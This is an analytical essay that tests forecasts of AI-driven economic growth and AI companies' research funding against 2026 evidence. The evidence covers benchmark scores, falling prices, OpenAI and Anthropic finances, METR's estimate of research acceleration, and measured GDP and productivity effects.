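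Jones and Tonetti conclude that past growth depended on using machines for more and more tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth through 2023. To measure automation, the economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and judge when machines had taken them over. This is a weak point because their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than people, 3.6 percentage points a year, drops to 0.1 if automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

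Their model also includes a research feedback loop, so automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures are from the paper's March 2026 version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. It predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones imagines.

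Weak links therefore delay explosive growth but may not prevent it. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of these links. GATE also treats tasks as complements, so it differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly on how strong the bottlenecks are and how quickly investment can remove them.

Harsimony's expectation that companies will have to solve tasks one at a time fits the weak links model well. But by selling RL-as-a-service, these companies would also remove the bottlenecks. The model gives a rough estimate of the pace required. With a steady capital share, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to growth, where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0.3, the historical pace of 1.7% a year adds about 2.4 percentage points. To add 30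 points, firms would have to automate about 21% of the remaining tasks every year.

That pace looks very difficult if every insurer, hospital and factory needs a new dataset and a new way to check results. General models that learn unfamiliar work from a few examples would make it easier, but Harsimony expects companies to give up trying to build such models.

### Who would pay for the research

Several of these models assume that research continues to be funded. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research gets a constant share of output. In the economic loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, higher output pays for more research. Harsimony expects AI companies to cut training and research when the returns disappoint, after which rivals catch up. Returns could also disappoint partly because rivals copy quickly.

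The return to the company that pays for research can be much lower than the return to society. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a better model, which saves its users $500 million a year for ten years. The total benefit is $5 billion, ignoring that later savings are worth less than earlier ones. If rivals match the model after six months and competition eliminates the profit, the company can earn at most $250 million from its lead. It loses at least $750 million on an investment that leaves society $4 billion better off. The company would need to keep its lead for at least two years to recover its costs.

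Cheaper research does not necessarily solve this. If AI cuts the cost of the project to $100 million, a six-month lead becomes profitable. But rivals can use the same AI to catch up faster. If their delay also shrinks by a factor of ten, the lead lasts about 18 days and earns $25 million, so the company still loses money. Trammell and Korinek describe this problem in Schumpeterian models, where faster invention shortens the time each company has to profit and can stop companies from investing enough to keep growth accelerating.

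Competition can also cause companies to spend too much on research. A company might spend $1 billion to develop a slightly better model that would take $2 billion of profit from a rival, even if users gained only $50 million. This incentive could keep research budgets high while the leaders still had profits to take from each other, but it would disappear once competition had removed those profits.

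Harsimony's description of the chip industry suggests another source of funding for AI research. Better models could increase demand for chips even if every AI company had access to those models, and a monopoly chipmaker would keep much of the resulting profit. It would therefore have a reason to fund research whose results its customers could copy.

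## Where they disagree, and the evidence so far

Harsimony expected AI companies to cut research once large training runs disappointed them, whereas in several growth models rising income continually funds more research. So far the companies have kept spending. The evidence better supports some of Harsimony's narrower claims, such as the gap between performance on benchmarks and in practical work.

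### Returns to further AI development

In late 2025, Harsimony wrote that progress on real-world tasks had slowed and that AI companies had quietly used up the available ways to scale. Test scores then rose faster than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most, but had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

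Todd attributes part of the error to expecting scores to rise by the same number of points each year. If a score goes from 10% to 20% in a year, adding ten points a year gives 40% two years later, but doubling each year gives 80%.

These results count against the claim that companies had run out of ways to scale. They are weaker evidence against Harsimony's argument that data limits AI, because Harsimony had exempted work that computers can check, which includes much of mathematics and programming. Few people expected this exception to matter so much. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution its AI agents had found to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

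*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers better support for Harsimony. It compares benchmark results with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The usual measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish at a given success rate. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives about 27 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and the estimate for Google is about nine minutes. For the same models, the gap between benchmark and internal results is still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers, which are less common in real work.

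But poor performance on practical work doesn't mean progress is slowing. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Some of that rise may come from staff choosing more suitable tasks, but it is still hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

The leading companies are also still trying to build general AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announces that the company has built an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He describes the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails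 at this.

Harsimony set no date for companies to give up on general AI, so they still could, but they have had little financial reason to do so yet. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. The risk is that the companies have planned for this growth to continue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the commitments equal nearly 12 years of revenue at that rate. If growth stalled, cutting back would be painful, much as Harsimony warns.

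Harsimony was more accurate about task-by-task automation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to agents that help customers automate work. Sales to businesses now make up more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Other providers let customers fine-tune open-weight models by training them further on examples of a particular task. Activant Capital, an investment firm, lists Cursor, Perplexity, Notion and Shopify among the companies using such models, and Notion reports that this cut its response time from two seconds to 0.35 seconds. Harsimony presented this business as an alternative to pursuing general AI, but OpenAI is doing both.

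### Competition and price

Harsimony estimated that open-weight models trailed the best ones by about three months on benchmarks and six to eight months in practice. Activant Capital found a benchmark gap of about six months when it compared GLM 5.2, then the leading open-weight model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The gap may have changed since OpenAI released the GPT-6 series. If benchmarks overstate how well open-weight models work in practice, as Harsimony's estimates suggest, the practical gap was longer than six months. Rivals had not caught up, but a lead of that length still leaves little time to recover the cost of a large training run.

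Prices have fallen at least as fast as Harsimony predicted. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall takes less than two years. The cost per question of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

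This fall in price happened without the steps that Harsimony thought would lead to it. The big companies did not first abandon large training runs, and the fall does not show that competition has squeezed their margins. Suppose a company charges 20 cents for work that costs it 10. If better software cuts the cost to one cent and the company charges two, the price has fallen tenfold but the company still keeps half of it. The competition Harsimony expected would push the price toward one cent.

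There are signs of downward pressure on prices. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, and Todd thinks competition from open-weight models keeps prices below what the work is worth to customers. But computing power is in short supply, and a company that can sell everything it produces has less reason to cut its prices. In May 2026, Epoch AI said demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was outgrowing supply. As an example of how quickly use can grow, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

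People often cite OpenAI's accounts as evidence that selling AI loses money. The figures below come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The second-quarter revenue and both cost figures are calculated from the reported losses and margins.

| OpenAI in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
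| Adjusted operating costs | about $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss leaves out pay in shares, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. It also differs from the cash the company used up, because accounts spread the cost of some purchases over several years.

A loss of this size doesn't show that inference is unprofitable, because the $20.9 billion covers research, training and salaries as well as answering requests, including those from free users. If serving paying customers cost $5 billion, OpenAI would have made $5 billion from them and spent it, along with much more, on everything else. If serving them cost $12 billion, it would have lost money on its basic product. The published totals fit either case, so Harsimony's claim that flagship models are already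 profitable could be true even though OpenAI as a whole loses money.

Anthropic's results are mixed too. Mowshowitz reports that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it then returned to an operating loss in the third quarter as growth slowed and costs rose. Harsimony's forecast that competition will bring profits close to zero has not been settled. Settling it would require figures on what each company earns from inference alone, before research and training costs.

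### Automation of research

Harsimony expects an automated researcher to produce a burst of progress and then run short of data. If the research feedback loop is strong enough, progress would instead keep accelerating. Either way, AI should first speed up research, and there is now some evidence that it does.

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's figures from November. Success rates rose on two-to-four-hour tasks, and on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours they rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Results depend heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

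Finishing tasks faster speeds up research only if those tasks were holding it back. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would at most double the pace. Commenters on a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, make the related point that easier coding lets people test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common.

OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. Its staff run more experiments than before, but the company warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as such measures. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of 2026 needed at least one human intervention, and staff still complain about the agents' judgment. Computing power also limits the number of experiments, and OpenAI acquired much more of it over the same period,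 so it is harder to tell how much the agents contributed.

Checking also takes time. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from one of its models. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Over 11 weeks, METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic by examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and by interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

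METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Naam's objection also applies, because faster progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messier work.

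Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a stronger conclusion. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" the company's progress, defined as roughly doubling the earlier pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic appears to have crossed that threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

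The feedback loop can sustain itself if each new step goes faster than the last. If progress instead returns to its old pace once the easy improvements are gone, Harsimony's burst is the better description. A single estimate of the current pace can't distinguish these cases. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is mild evidence against the burst ending early.

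There is also slight evidence that AI is contributing ideas. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that The Rundown AI describes, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. This counts somewhat against Harsimony's view that little remains to be discovered about training methods, though a few insights don't show how many more there are to find.

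### The wider economy

AI's measured effect on output is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far. Much of the spending goes on imports such as chips, which don't add to GDP because it counts only domestic production. Including the effect of the stock market boom raises Furman's estimate to about 0.6%.

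These are one-time gains in the level of output from building data centers, not from using AI. If the 0.6% arrived over two years, it added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain from using AI "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years.

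Adoption figures help explain why. Census Bureau surveys, which Fortune reported in December 2026, show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. But a business counts as a user whether it has automated a department or has one employee who drafts letters with a chatbot. Todd cites a narrower measure, which found that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI assistance at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time for each of those tasks by a third, it would save about 1.9% of all working time. Spread over three years, that would add around 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations.

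Growth has been ordinary so far, which neither confirms Harsimony's case nor refutes the growth models. Harsimony made no forecast of growth, and growth would also be ordinary if AI were very useful but businesses were slow to adopt it. The models' fastest growth depends on far more automation than has happened yet. For example, the singularity that Davidson and colleagues simulate requires full automation of software research, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they receive. Jones and Tonetti's slower path would look much like ordinary growth for decades.

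The default forecast of Epoch AI's GATE model, 23% growth in 2027, is at greater risk of being wrong because world growth would have to rise about eightfold almost immediately. Potlogea and Ho doubted it themselves. If AI could do 30% of economically useful tasks and growth still stayed near 3%, that would cast serious doubt on GATE's more basic claim about how growth responds to automation.
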